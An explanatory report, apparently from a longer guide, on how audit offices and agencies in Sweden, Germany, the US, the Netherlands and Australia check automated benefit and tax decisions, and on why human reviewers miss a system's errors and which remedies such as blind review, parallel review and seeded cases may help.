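The Transport Agency's reason is weaker than it sounds, because a clean sample proves little unless it is large, and a clean result from 2017 is not evidence that a system works correctly after programmers changed it in 2019. The agency had some reason to concentrate on its officials' work, because when it investigated wrong permits it usually traced the mistake to a manual step. But it was now learning of errors in fully automated permits only when a member of the public or an official noticed one, and someone who wrongly receives a permit is unlikely to report it.

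The Tax Agency relied on testing, which can show that software applies its rules correctly but not that an employer reported the right salary. If the salary is wrong and the taxpayer approves the return without noticing, the return falls into the group that the agency left out of its sample. The agency also had officials check returns that looked risky, but the officials skipped some of the checks the case system assigned them. In 2019 the agency's own analysts questioned whether its controls were credible. The figures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many checks the officials skipped.

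The Social Insurance Agency had the best evidence that something was wrong. In 2016 it examined 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. Given the sample size, the true share of cases with errors was probably between 8% and 12%. Applicants made the errors, some of them deliberately. For several years the agency had recognised a large risk that parents were claiming benefit for days they worked.

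Staff at all three agencies told the auditors that they had found no programming faults in these decisions, because the software was applying the rules correctly to false information. But a decision is still wrong if a full review would change it, whoever caused the mistake. An agency that looks only for programming faults can report no errors even when one case in ten contains one.

The Social Insurance Agency replied that it was reorganising its checks. Targeted checks do find more errors of a known kind, but the agency dropped the old check after June 2020 and had not introduced the new ones by October. In September 2019 it had also started to check 10,000 random cases, which officials were supposed to finish in April 2020 but had still not finished in October. The agency knew how to run such checks, because it already had both random and risk-based ones for temporary parental benefit,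 which it had automated in 2006.

Two other practices made errors harder to find. Officials who suspected an error outside the task on their screen in a parental benefit case were supposed to leave it alone and trust the system to refer the case again if necessary. When the agency's lawyers reviewed automated decisions on temporary parental benefit, they could not fully judge whether the system had investigated enough, because the files contained so little of what it had looked up. The agency's annual quality analysis rated the automated process for parental benefit as good, although it was based on a follow-up that did not include automated decisions.

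Riksrevisionen concluded that, with automation, people got decisions faster at no extra administrative cost and agencies treated similar cases more alike. It recommended that the Transport Agency consider automating more permits, but told all three agencies to follow up their automated decisions to make sure they were correct.

### Sweden in 2026: correct software, outdated incomes

Later reports on the Social Insurance Agency describe some of the same weaknesses. *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) covers how the agency selects claims for officials to examine when it compensates employers for high sick pay costs. Officials examined few claims compared with the number of employers who received money. The agency's selection profile was hard to evaluate because there was no random sample for comparison. The agency believed the profile was accurate because most of the examined claims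 were refused, but the most common reason for refusal was that the employer had not answered a request for more information. Employers may fail to reply for many reasons, so a refusal does not prove that the profile had picked a bad claim.

The agency also used a machine-learning model to select people for fraud investigations. It suspended the model after journalists reported in 2024 that the model was discriminatory and the data protection authority intervened in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The model did not decide benefits, but the case shows how much can depend on outsiders when an agency's own checks fall short.

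The most thorough later evidence comes from Riksrevisionen's *Fastställande av SGI* (2026), a separate audit rather than a formal follow-up of the one from 2020. It covers SGI, the agency's estimate of what a person will earn in a year, which determines the size of sickness benefit, parental benefit and several other payments. The agency makes about 9 million SGI decisions a year. In about 7.5 million of them, it reuses an earlier figure after limited checks, and it requires a new examination only if that figure is more than five years old.

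Riksrevisionen's method annex, *Bilaga 1. Metod registerstudie* (2026), describes how the auditors measured the decisions directly by comparing the agency's figures with wage statistics. These statistics come largely from employers' payroll systems and covered about 2.8 million employees in 2024. The auditors calculated what each person's SGI should have been and counted the agency's figure as a match if it was within 5%. They called the deviation systematic if the share of figures that were too low and the share that were too high differed by at least 10 percentage points.

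When someone had reported new income details and the agency had checked them, about four in five figures matched, and the rest were too high about as often as too low. When the agency reused an old figure, accuracy fell as the figure got older, and the errors mostly disadvantaged the recipient. The gap was usually between 5% and 20%. Many applicants had confirmed that their old details still applied even though their income had changed.

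The auditors warn against treating a single mismatch as a wrong decision, since overtime varies from month to month and a file may record circumstances that are missing from the statistics. Such differences should roughly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of cases, but these did not. Private-sector manual workers, employees of municipalities and regions, and people without higher education were more likely than others to get a low figure based on old information. That comparison leaves out people whose income was above the benefit ceiling, because a higher figure would not have raised their payments.

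Fully automated decisions on new income details matched more often than the others, even after the auditors adjusted for part-time work, hourly pay and other differences. The agency mainly automates simple cases, which weakens this as evidence for automation. Its system compares the declared income with tax data before deciding alone, so the harder cases go to officials.

Earlier reviews had correctly found that the automatic checks on SGI worked as intended. But the procedure the software followed let old figures stand, so the checks did not help a parent whose pay had risen since anyone last checked it. Discovering the problem required comparing the decisions with information from outside the process.

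The agency's internal auditors had raised the same issue in April 2025. They could not find a traceable risk assessment for the 7.5 million decisions, and the most relevant check they could find had ended in 2014. The agency analysed the risk only during Riksrevisionen's audit, and called the result a first step in discussions about the future. The agency knew far more about its officials' mistakes. For instance, it had reviewed 300 decisions on whether unemployed people could keep an earlier SGI and found that officials had misapplied the rules in 39% of them.

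Checking had improved in some ways since 2020. The agency's internal control unit now included automated handling in its checks. But regular quality reviews of SGI covered only one department, and a different department handled parental benefits, which made up most of the decisions.

The audit also shows how an agency can mislead itself with its own measurements. To cope with a tight budget, the agency told officials from May 2023 to October 2024 to accept the income applicants declared unless something obviously contradicted it. It estimated that this caused errors in about 2% of cases, and later in about 4%, and used these low figures to justify extending the arrangement. But analysts had based the estimates on a comparison with earlier months that they took to be normal, even though two departments had already introduced their own shortcuts in 2022. The analyst who wrote the analysis noticed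 strange variations in the data but could not explain them.

The manager responsible for SGI defended the shortcuts as a reasonable balance between paying people on time and paying the right amount. Officials who disliked approving figures they thought were wrong also told the auditors that the alternative was to leave people without money. That is a fair reason for the decision, but the estimate is still flawed. Requests to reconsider SGI decisions rose from about 4,100 in 2022 to 9,400 in 2024, an increase the agency attributes partly to the shortcuts. In 2024 it changed 64% of the decisions it reconsidered. Officials made most of these decisions, but the same mistake is easy to make with software. If the housing agency compares this year's error rate with last year's, it has to know which rules and procedures were in force in each month.

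### Rhineland-Palatinate: random selection without a thorough review

Germany's Fiscal Code requires tax offices to check some cases at random. Starting with the tax year 2018, the state tax office in Rhineland-Palatinate lowered the share of randomly selected cases from 3% to 2%, the same as in the other states. Since the state's offices handle more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2% would still amount to about 26,000 cases, far more than are needed to estimate an error rate.

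The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state's audit court, reviewed 488 assessments from the random selection at four tax offices. It found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. The officials had set the tax too low by a net total of more than €175,000, or about €600 for each defective assessment. They had also accepted €2.1 million in income and deductions without examining them properly.

The 60% figure measures the quality of the human check, which was supposed to reveal what the software had missed. The auditors counted a defect when officials had made a mistake that could affect the tax or had not looked into the facts sufficiently. The figure is therefore not the software's error rate or the share of taxpayers who paid the wrong amount.

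Officials were supposed to examine these cases comprehensively, but the auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between these reviews and those in which officials only had to deal with individual prompts. Taxpayers now send in few receipts with their returns, so a comprehensive review often means asking for them. The officials took steps to establish the facts in only one in five cases. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they failed to make simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work.

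The auditors also found that the taxpayer's original information was recorded incorrectly in almost 40% of the cases they examined, often under the wrong code. Officials did not mark the figures they changed, so an analyst could not reliably compare what the taxpayer had declared with what the official had decided.

These faults affect more than the sampled cases, because working groups of the federal government and the states use the results of random checks to decide which risk rules to change. If officials overlook an error in a random case, the case is counted in the statistics as one that the filter rightly let through.

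The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it trained them. It also said that they were now changing more of the randomly selected returns. This is encouraging, though a higher rate of changes could also mean that the returns contained more errors. A second audit, covering cases handled after the training, would be better evidence.

The auditors wanted the office to go further and write down what a comprehensive review involves. They said reviewers should not ignore amounts because they are small, should request the necessary documents and record their reasoning, and should not accept a claim just because it seems "credible and plausible". The office agreed to look at its instructions but rejected a proposal that section heads sign off on random cases, saying this did not fit the nationwide approval system then under development. It also disagreed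 that its evaluation was inadequate. The evaluation had relied mainly on the average extra tax officials collected from random cases, and the auditors objected that an average does not show why a return was wrong.

When the audit court published its report, it considered three demands unresolved: detailed instructions, greater involvement of section heads, and close study of enough individual cases. It accepted that the office had at least begun to act on the others, including the demand for full reviews.

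The state could review fewer cases more thoroughly. If it examined 2,600 random cases a year instead of 26,000, it could spend ten times as long on each and still measure an error rate of 2% to within about half a percentage point. The drawback is that taxpayers would be less likely to be checked at random, and the tax office says these checks also deter false claims. However, they may not deter much if nobody asks for receipts.

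### Bavaria: an argument about quality teams

Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin found similar defects. Bavaria's audit office, the ORH, criticised the risk management system in its 2022 report, and the state parliament told the government to fix the faults and report back. The Bavarian findings also led to a dispute over whether special teams should oversee the quality of random checks.

The finance ministry answered in November 2022 that it had considered quality teams and decided against them, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. In ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023), the auditors replied that no such evidence could have been expected, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. They added that if the ministry did not want the teams, it should at least propose an alternative.

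Both sides had a point. The ministry was right that nobody had shown the teams worked, but that was a reason to test them rather than drop the idea. Bavaria could have given teams to a random half of its tax offices for a year and had outside reviewers recheck a few hundred random cases from each half. Instead, the parliament's budget committee decided in June 2023 that the government should report again on concrete measures to improve the random checks. The new deadline was 30 November 2024, two years after the first, and the committee did not decide what officials should do differently.

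### The US Board of Veterans' Appeals: does review make decisions better?

The German and Swedish audits do not show whether a properly organised review would have helped. The best evidence on this comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide veterans' appeals against benefits decisions. People make these decisions, which often involve medical evidence and difficult judgments.

For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If a reviewer found a legal error, the team wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before the veteran received it. The board wanted to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts reversed.

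Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated the random selection of drafts for review as an experiment. Reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average in every other respect, so any later difference in appeals or reversals should come from the review. With data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, they could have detected even a small effect, but they found no appreciable effect on either appeals or reversals.

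Ho and colleagues concluded from the board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. They explain that the board had given it two incompatible jobs, helping judges correct errors and producing the accuracy rate that the board reports. Each error the team flags gives judges a chance to correct a decision but also lowers the reported rate. A narrow definition of error keeps the rate high, but it also means that most of the decisions a court might fault go out unchanged.

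The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found much the same conflict several years later, in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Out of respect for the judges' discretion, reviewers could report only errors that the board considered "undebatable". A majority of the review team and its chief had to agree that something was an error. The judge could then ignore the error, and the board did not track whether judges corrected decisions before sending them out.

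The sampling was sound. Each month the board drew about 300 cases, split between its older and newer appeal procedures, enough to estimate accuracy under each to within about five percentage points. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure, so the board reported an accuracy of 91.9%, almost exactly its target of 92%. Yet over three years, the court that hears further appeals sent back, at least in part, about 80% of the board decisions that came before it.

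The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, because the court sees only decisions that veterans chose to appeal. Its cases therefore resemble a risk-based sample and don't show that 80% of all the board's decisions were wrong. The board also argued that courts rarely reverse its decisions outright. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, which the board regards as a subjective standard. In many cases, the parties agreed to the return without a judge examining the case. Court officials countered that such agreements generally acknowledge an error or a need for more information.

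Still, a veteran who reads that the board is 92% accurate would probably not guess that the figure leaves out most of the problems that lead courts to return cases. The figure also helps explain why review made so little difference. If reviewers flag 8% of drafts, review changes only about one draft in twelve, even if judges correct every flagged error.

GAO also found that the board could not fully support its statistics. A single official calculated the accuracy rates, nobody checked the calculations, and there were no written procedures. The board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined. For 2020, it supplied one file with 208 errors and another with 199, and officials could not explain the difference. The board broadly agreed with three of GAO's four recommendations, including one to write procedures for calculating accuracy. It disagreed with the fourth,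 which was to study whether its judges decide consistently.

Only some of this carries over to automated decisions. The housing agency's reviewers don't have to defer to a judge's discretion, because a rent figure that includes heating is simply wrong. A correction can also achieve more. A letter to a judge fixes one decision at best, but if a reviewer discovers that the lease reader is using the wrong sum, the agency can fix the error for every future applicant. The board's disappointing result therefore doesn't prove that checking software is pointless.

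The conflict between measuring errors and correcting them is the same whether judges or software make the decisions. A process owner who is assessed on the error rate has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of error. The agency should settle the definition before anyone sees the results, and someone other than the process owner should apply it.

The housing agency could run a similar experiment. Officials would review 400 randomly chosen decisions a month before issuing them, and the agency would compare complaints and appeals with those in the other 9,600 cases. Complaints and appeals normally lead the agency to change 0.6% of its decisions. If prior review halved that to 0.3%, the agency would need about 4,400 reviewed cases, or eleven months, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would measure only the direct effect on the reviewed cases. If officials also used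 what they learned to repair the system, the other cases would benefit too, and the comparison would understate the value of the review.

### The Netherlands: auditing the controls around the system

An auditor can also examine the conditions under which a system operates, without reopening its decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) did this with nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. Some only supported officials, while others partly automated the decisions. One of the nine, which resembles the invented housing agency's system, pays rent allowance automatically if an application meets all the conditions and otherwise passes the case to an official.

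The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors drew one up in 2021 after consulting government organisations. They checked each algorithm against this list, and three of the nine met every requirement. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and the department that awards rent allowance had weaknesses in its general IT controls. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.

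The auditors had selected algorithms with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short. It also does not show how many people received the wrong rent allowance, because whether an algorithm meets the requirements for access control and documentation does not determine whether it calculates allowances correctly.

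The audit came closest to examining whether results were correct in the case of the National Office for Identity Data. The office had outsourced an algorithm that assesses the quality of passport photographs, and it could not independently verify the assessments. The auditors saw a risk of discrimination. An agency in this position cannot meaningfully supervise the system, however good its dashboard is, because it has nothing to compare the contractor's results with. The office could start by having its own staff judge a few hundred randomly selected photographs without seeing the algorithm's answers.

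According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state secretary for digitisation responded immediately and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm is not always the safe choice. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which the auditors said leaves officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

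### Australia: when the law changes and the software does not

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) is examining automated decisions at Centrelink, the benefits service run by Services Australia, a government agency. The audit plan, *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, covers oversight and risk management, how well the agency carries out selected automation projects, and whether the decisions are transparent and subject to suitable quality checks. The ANAO was still collecting evidence in 2026 and invited the public to contribute until 26 July.

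The Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier investigation, *Automation* (2025), shows why agencies have reason to check automated decisions. It examines decisions that cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances. The system had not been updated to reflect a change in the law. The Ombudsman recommended that agencies keep their systems in line with law and policy and test them continually.

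This kind of fault is especially hard to find by testing software against its own specification, because the system will pass if the specification still describes the old law. A reviewer who rechecks a random case will find the error only by consulting the current statute, not by following an agency checklist that repeats the outdated rule. Someone at the housing agency should therefore compare the review checklist with the law at regular intervals and whenever Parliament amends it.

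In January 2026, Australian auditors reported that Services Australia had overpaid pensioners by A$3.67 billion and underpaid them by A$1.33 billion over three years, according to Accounting Times' *Services Australia blundered $5bn in pension payments in 3 years, audit finds* (2026). Undeclared or incorrectly declared assets caused almost three-quarters of the total. The figures cover all pension payments, not just automated decisions, but they point to the same problem as the Swedish parental benefits, where an agency can apply its rules correctly and still pay the wrong amount because the facts are wrong.

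### What a national audit office can add

An audit office has several advantages over an AI supervisor inside an agency. It does not depend on the agency's management, so it has no stake in making the accuracy rate look good. It can redo the agency's checks, as the auditors did in Rhineland-Palatinate. It can also use outside data, as in the Swedish comparison with wage statistics, which revealed a pattern that the agency had not found in its own files.

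Audit offices rarely examine automated decisions. The two Swedish audits came almost six years apart and covered different decisions, and a fault that begins the month after an audit can continue for years. Auditors also generally recommend changes and leave others to make them. Bavaria's government could reject the quality teams its auditors recommended, and the board in Washington could reject a study of its judges' consistency. Parliaments can increase the pressure by asking for progress reports. Sweden's national audit office gives the parliament's finance committee a yearly follow-up report so that members can judge whether its audits have improved administration (Riksrevisionen, 2025).

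An audit office would be most useful if it regularly rechecked a small random sample of decisions that the agency had already checked. Suppose auditors recheck 100 of the housing agency's 400 monthly reviews and find 4 errors where the agency's reviewers found 2. The sample is too small to measure the reviewers' performance precisely, but by repeating the check each quarter, auditors would soon learn whether reviewers routinely miss half of the errors. The agency could then correct its reported error rate and find out what its reviewers are overlooking.

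## Why do reviewers miss a machine's errors, and what helps?

Reviewers miss a machine's errors because they see its answer before they have formed their own, rarely come across a mistake, have too little time, or expect trouble if they overrule it. An explanation from the system can also make a wrong answer look sound. Agencies can address each of these causes, though researchers have tested few of the remedies in benefits offices. An agency can also measure how many errors its reviewers miss by placing cases with known errors among the real ones.

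### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong output or to overlook a problem that the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers have observed both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks, and it cites evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis with AI. An official at the housing agency makes the first error by approving a rent that wrongly includes heating. The same official may overlook a second adult named in the lease because the screen shows no warning about household size.

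The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and even the experienced ones were affected.

The effort needed to disagree also matters. The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A case system that requires one click to approve a result but a written justification to change it would probably discourage corrections in the same way.

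How often people accept a wrong answer from a machine depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did identification tasks with advice from an AI system. On easy tasks where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice. The comparison does not show whether the cadets did better because of their training or because of the kind of person who goes to West Point.

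*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other participants came from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where people earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result. Laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate the bias among officials who know and care about their cases, though officials with quotas have much the same reason to hurry as online workers.

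### What 95% agreement means

Some researchers measure automation bias by how often people agree with the machine, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did in an experiment on parole decisions. Agreement is easy to count, but it includes cases where the machine was right.

Police in Spain use a statistical tool called VioGén to score the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The score determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise it if they see a higher risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study, so it describes how officers worked more than a decade ago.

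Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are delegating their judgment to the system. That may well be true, but the 95% figure alone does not prove it. The police could test this by having officers assess a random set of cases without seeing the score. Eticas had offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit with access to the system, but that audit never took place, so Eticas had to work without that access.

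A low risk score that nobody questions can leave a victim unprotected. In Madrid in 2022, police accepted VioGén's low-risk rating for Lobna Hemid, and she went home without further protection. Her husband stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) also reports that the tool has reduced repeat attacks overall, so a tool can improve decisions on average and still produce wrong scores that an officer needs to catch.

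### Rare errors and too little time

People become less vigilant when the system they monitor seldom fails, which the EDPS calls a well-documented problem. At an error rate of 2%, an official at the housing agency who reads 100 random files has a 13% chance of encountering no errors. The official also gets no signal after missing an error, so a week with two missed errors looks the same as a week with none.

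People tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, especially when time is short, according to a 2017 study of automation in aviation cited by the EDPS. An official at the housing agency who had to check 40 files in a seven-hour day would have about ten minutes for each, which is probably too little to read a long lease to the end. Eticas refers to research suggesting that Spanish officers questioned VioGén less as their workload grew.

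Managers can encourage reviewers to rush by rewarding output, as they did in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Instructions alone don't ensure a thorough review either, as German tax offices found when their officials treated randomly selected returns like any others.

### When overriding is risky

An official can recognise an error and still not correct it. The EDPS points out that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. An official can share the blame with the software for approving a wrong rent, but not for changing a correct one.

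From 2014 to 2019, for example, Poland's job centres used a rule-based algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on data such as age, education and work history. The group determined what help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed were in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third group, which reduced their chances of getting help.

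Advisers had the authority to change a person's group, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Automation bias is a poor explanation for why people follow a tool they consider useless. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, argues that researchers have paid too much attention to the limits of human thinking and too little to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. A course on automation bias would not have helped an adviser whose manager had forbidden changes.

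### Explanations that persuade

Having a system explain its recommendations does not necessarily help reviewers catch its errors. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

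The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen mention earlier research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and other research in which they persuaded people to follow wrong advice. In their own experiment, police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. An explanation could easily give an officer who already agrees another reason to stop checking. In the parole experiment, however, explanations about fairness made decisions fairer, and the EDPS cites a study in which simple explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and people had an incentive to get it right.

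These results are easier to reconcile if an explanation helps only when it makes the answer quicker to check. "Confidence 0.97, standard lease format" gives an official at the housing agency nothing to check. If the screen instead shows the line of the lease where the system found €780, along with the surrounding text, the official may see the words "including heating" next to the figure.

### People who overrule the machine when it is right

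A reviewer can also trust a system too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. The largest experiment with professionals found more algorithm aversion than automation bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the study online in summer 2023.

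The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers under time pressure and play a game that measured whether they paid back money. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how well a job applicant would work or how much a borrower would repay. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version used neither. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the two versions. They knew which version they had, and the researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

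The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

But the AI changed who got chosen. Working alone, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. People can therefore reject much of a machine's advice and still adopt its bias, so a high override rate does not show that they are correcting its errors.

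In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. The Commission's EU Policy Lab therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

The experiment is less informative about benefit decisions, because choosing between two job applicants leaves room for preference. The law determines the housing supplement, however, and whether a lease includes heating in the rent is a question of fact. Evidence from an unemployment office in Colorado is more relevant to that kind of task.

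Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight of the state's adjudicators work on old claims from people who had quit their jobs. In some weeks the adjudicators wrote their own follow-up questions to the claimant or employer, and in others a language model suggested topics and drafted questions for them to edit. The trial produced 788 drafts. Adjudicators usually edited the model's draft, but they used it unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time. The state's quality reviewers, who did not know who had written what, clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's originals.

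Magesh and colleagues found no sign of automation bias. That is encouraging, but the trial did not include deliberate errors, so the 22% may have been good drafts. People are also more likely to edit a draft than a finished decision with an "approve" button. The adjudicators, partly selected by managers, had no backlog and may have taken unusual care because they were in a trial. Even when the adjudicators worked without AI, reviewers preferred their questions to those originally sent in the same cases by 56% to 26%.

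The tool did not make the adjudicators faster or better on average, though all eight called it useful. The average time per draft fell by four seconds, a difference that chance could explain, and the quality reviewers liked drafts written with and without the model about equally. Checking and improving the model's drafts took up most of the time it saved. An agency that plans for careful review should not also expect the same officials to save a lot of time.

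### Does human oversight give false security?

If reviewers miss errors for so many reasons, laws that rely on them may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues this after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. In the published version, these are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about two controversial American risk assessment tools. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

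Green objects first that these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Green also argues that treating the official's presence as a safeguard makes the problem worse, because an agency can then adopt a faulty or controversial tool on the grounds that someone will be watching it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

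Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, rather than leave algorithms unsupervised or ban them altogether. An agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. The agency would publish its justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

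Green's criticism applies most directly to approval before the decision, because Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces its result. If the official approving decisions catches 60% of errors, the other 40% reach the public. In later checks, the same official can still help measure the system's error rate, provided the agency knows that the official catches 60%. Green's objection is therefore weaker against later checks, but only if someone tests the reviewers.

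The demand for evidence is reasonable, but an agency cannot fully prove that its oversight works before it has a system to oversee. It could run the system on past cases with known errors, or on real cases without putting the decisions into effect, and measure how many errors reviewers find. Finland's published deployment decisions already contain a legal justification, but Green would also want test results and public approval. It is less clear whether public approval would improve the system, because people may object to an unfair rule but are unlikely to spot that software for reading leases confuses two kinds of rent.

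The EDPS sets out four conditions, drawn from Sterz and colleagues (2024), that are necessary for oversight to work. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Polish advisers had a formal way to intervene, but many lacked the information or the freedom. The conditions can help identify what is missing in an office like that, but meeting them does not prove that an agency's reviews work, because an official who meets all four can still get bored and overlook an error.

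Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from the opposite assumption, that overseers will sometimes be careless, biased or self-interested. Laux (2023) calls his answer *institutionalised distrust*, an idea from democratic theory. As the EDPS summarises it, an agency would justify its use of the system in detail, limit how long people serve as overseers, involve more than one person and keep each body's mandate narrow. People could challenge decisions in court, and the agency would publish how its oversight works, including the results of tests. The proposal is meant to work despite human limits, which are Green's main point. It still needs testing, and involving several people does not guarantee that any of them is competent.

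Testing oversight requires agreement on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that such agreement is often missing, for instance when people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. It is then hard to prove that automation bias influenced an overseer, and expert testimony may be the only way to do so. The housing agency can test its reviewers more easily on rents and incomes than it could on a rule about "exceptional hardship".

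### Deciding first, or having two people decide

Hiding the system's answer until reviewers have recorded their own is useful in ordinary checks as well as for benchmarking. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias, and gives the example of radiologists who make their own judgment before they see the AI's. The method suits non-urgent work, such as later checks of benefit decisions.

The housing agency's official could enter the rent and household size from the lease before seeing the system's figures, without redoing the whole case. This would add perhaps a minute to each check and leave a record of how often the two sets of figures differ.

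A second reviewer can catch some of the errors the first one misses. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, from parallel review, where neither knows what the other decided. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84%, because both miss an error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval will probably catch fewer, for the same reason that people accept a machine's answer.

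Parallel review has another advantage, which is that it lets the agency estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two officials check the same 1,000 cases. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The first official found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that this official catches about 60% of errors. The 12 errors would then be 60% of the total:

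12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The two officials found 16 errors between them, so about 4 are still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because both officials will tend to miss the same ones. Having two officials check the same cases takes twice the staff time, so the agency might do it for a quarter of its monthly sample.

### Rotation and workload

Laux recommends rotation or fixed terms for supervisors so that they do not come to share the interests of the institution or the vendor. The housing agency could also rotate officials between random checks and referred cases. Officials who work on referrals see more errors and more unusual leases, which might help them notice problems when they return to routine files. Neither argument is based on a trial in a benefits office. Officials also need time to learn which mistakes a system makes, so it would be sensible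 to rotate only a few at a time.

The case for limiting workload is stronger, given what advisers in Poland said about their jobs and the research on time pressure. But an agency can't work out from this evidence how many files a reviewer can check properly in a day. The housing agency could find out by randomly assigning reviewers either 15 or 30 files a day and putting the same kinds of known errors into both sets. If the smaller load raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%, the agency would need about 150 known errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

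Shorter days at the screen will not help much if correcting an error is still tedious. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests making it as easy to correct a result as to accept it, which is an inexpensive change. If the agency wants written reasons for overrides, it could also ask for a short reason for a random selection of approvals, so that officials cannot avoid the extra work by always agreeing.

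### Placing known errors among real cases

A *seeded case* contains an error that the agency knows about but hasn't disclosed to the reviewer. Airport security uses the same idea, with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed the item. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep operators alert and help them learn.

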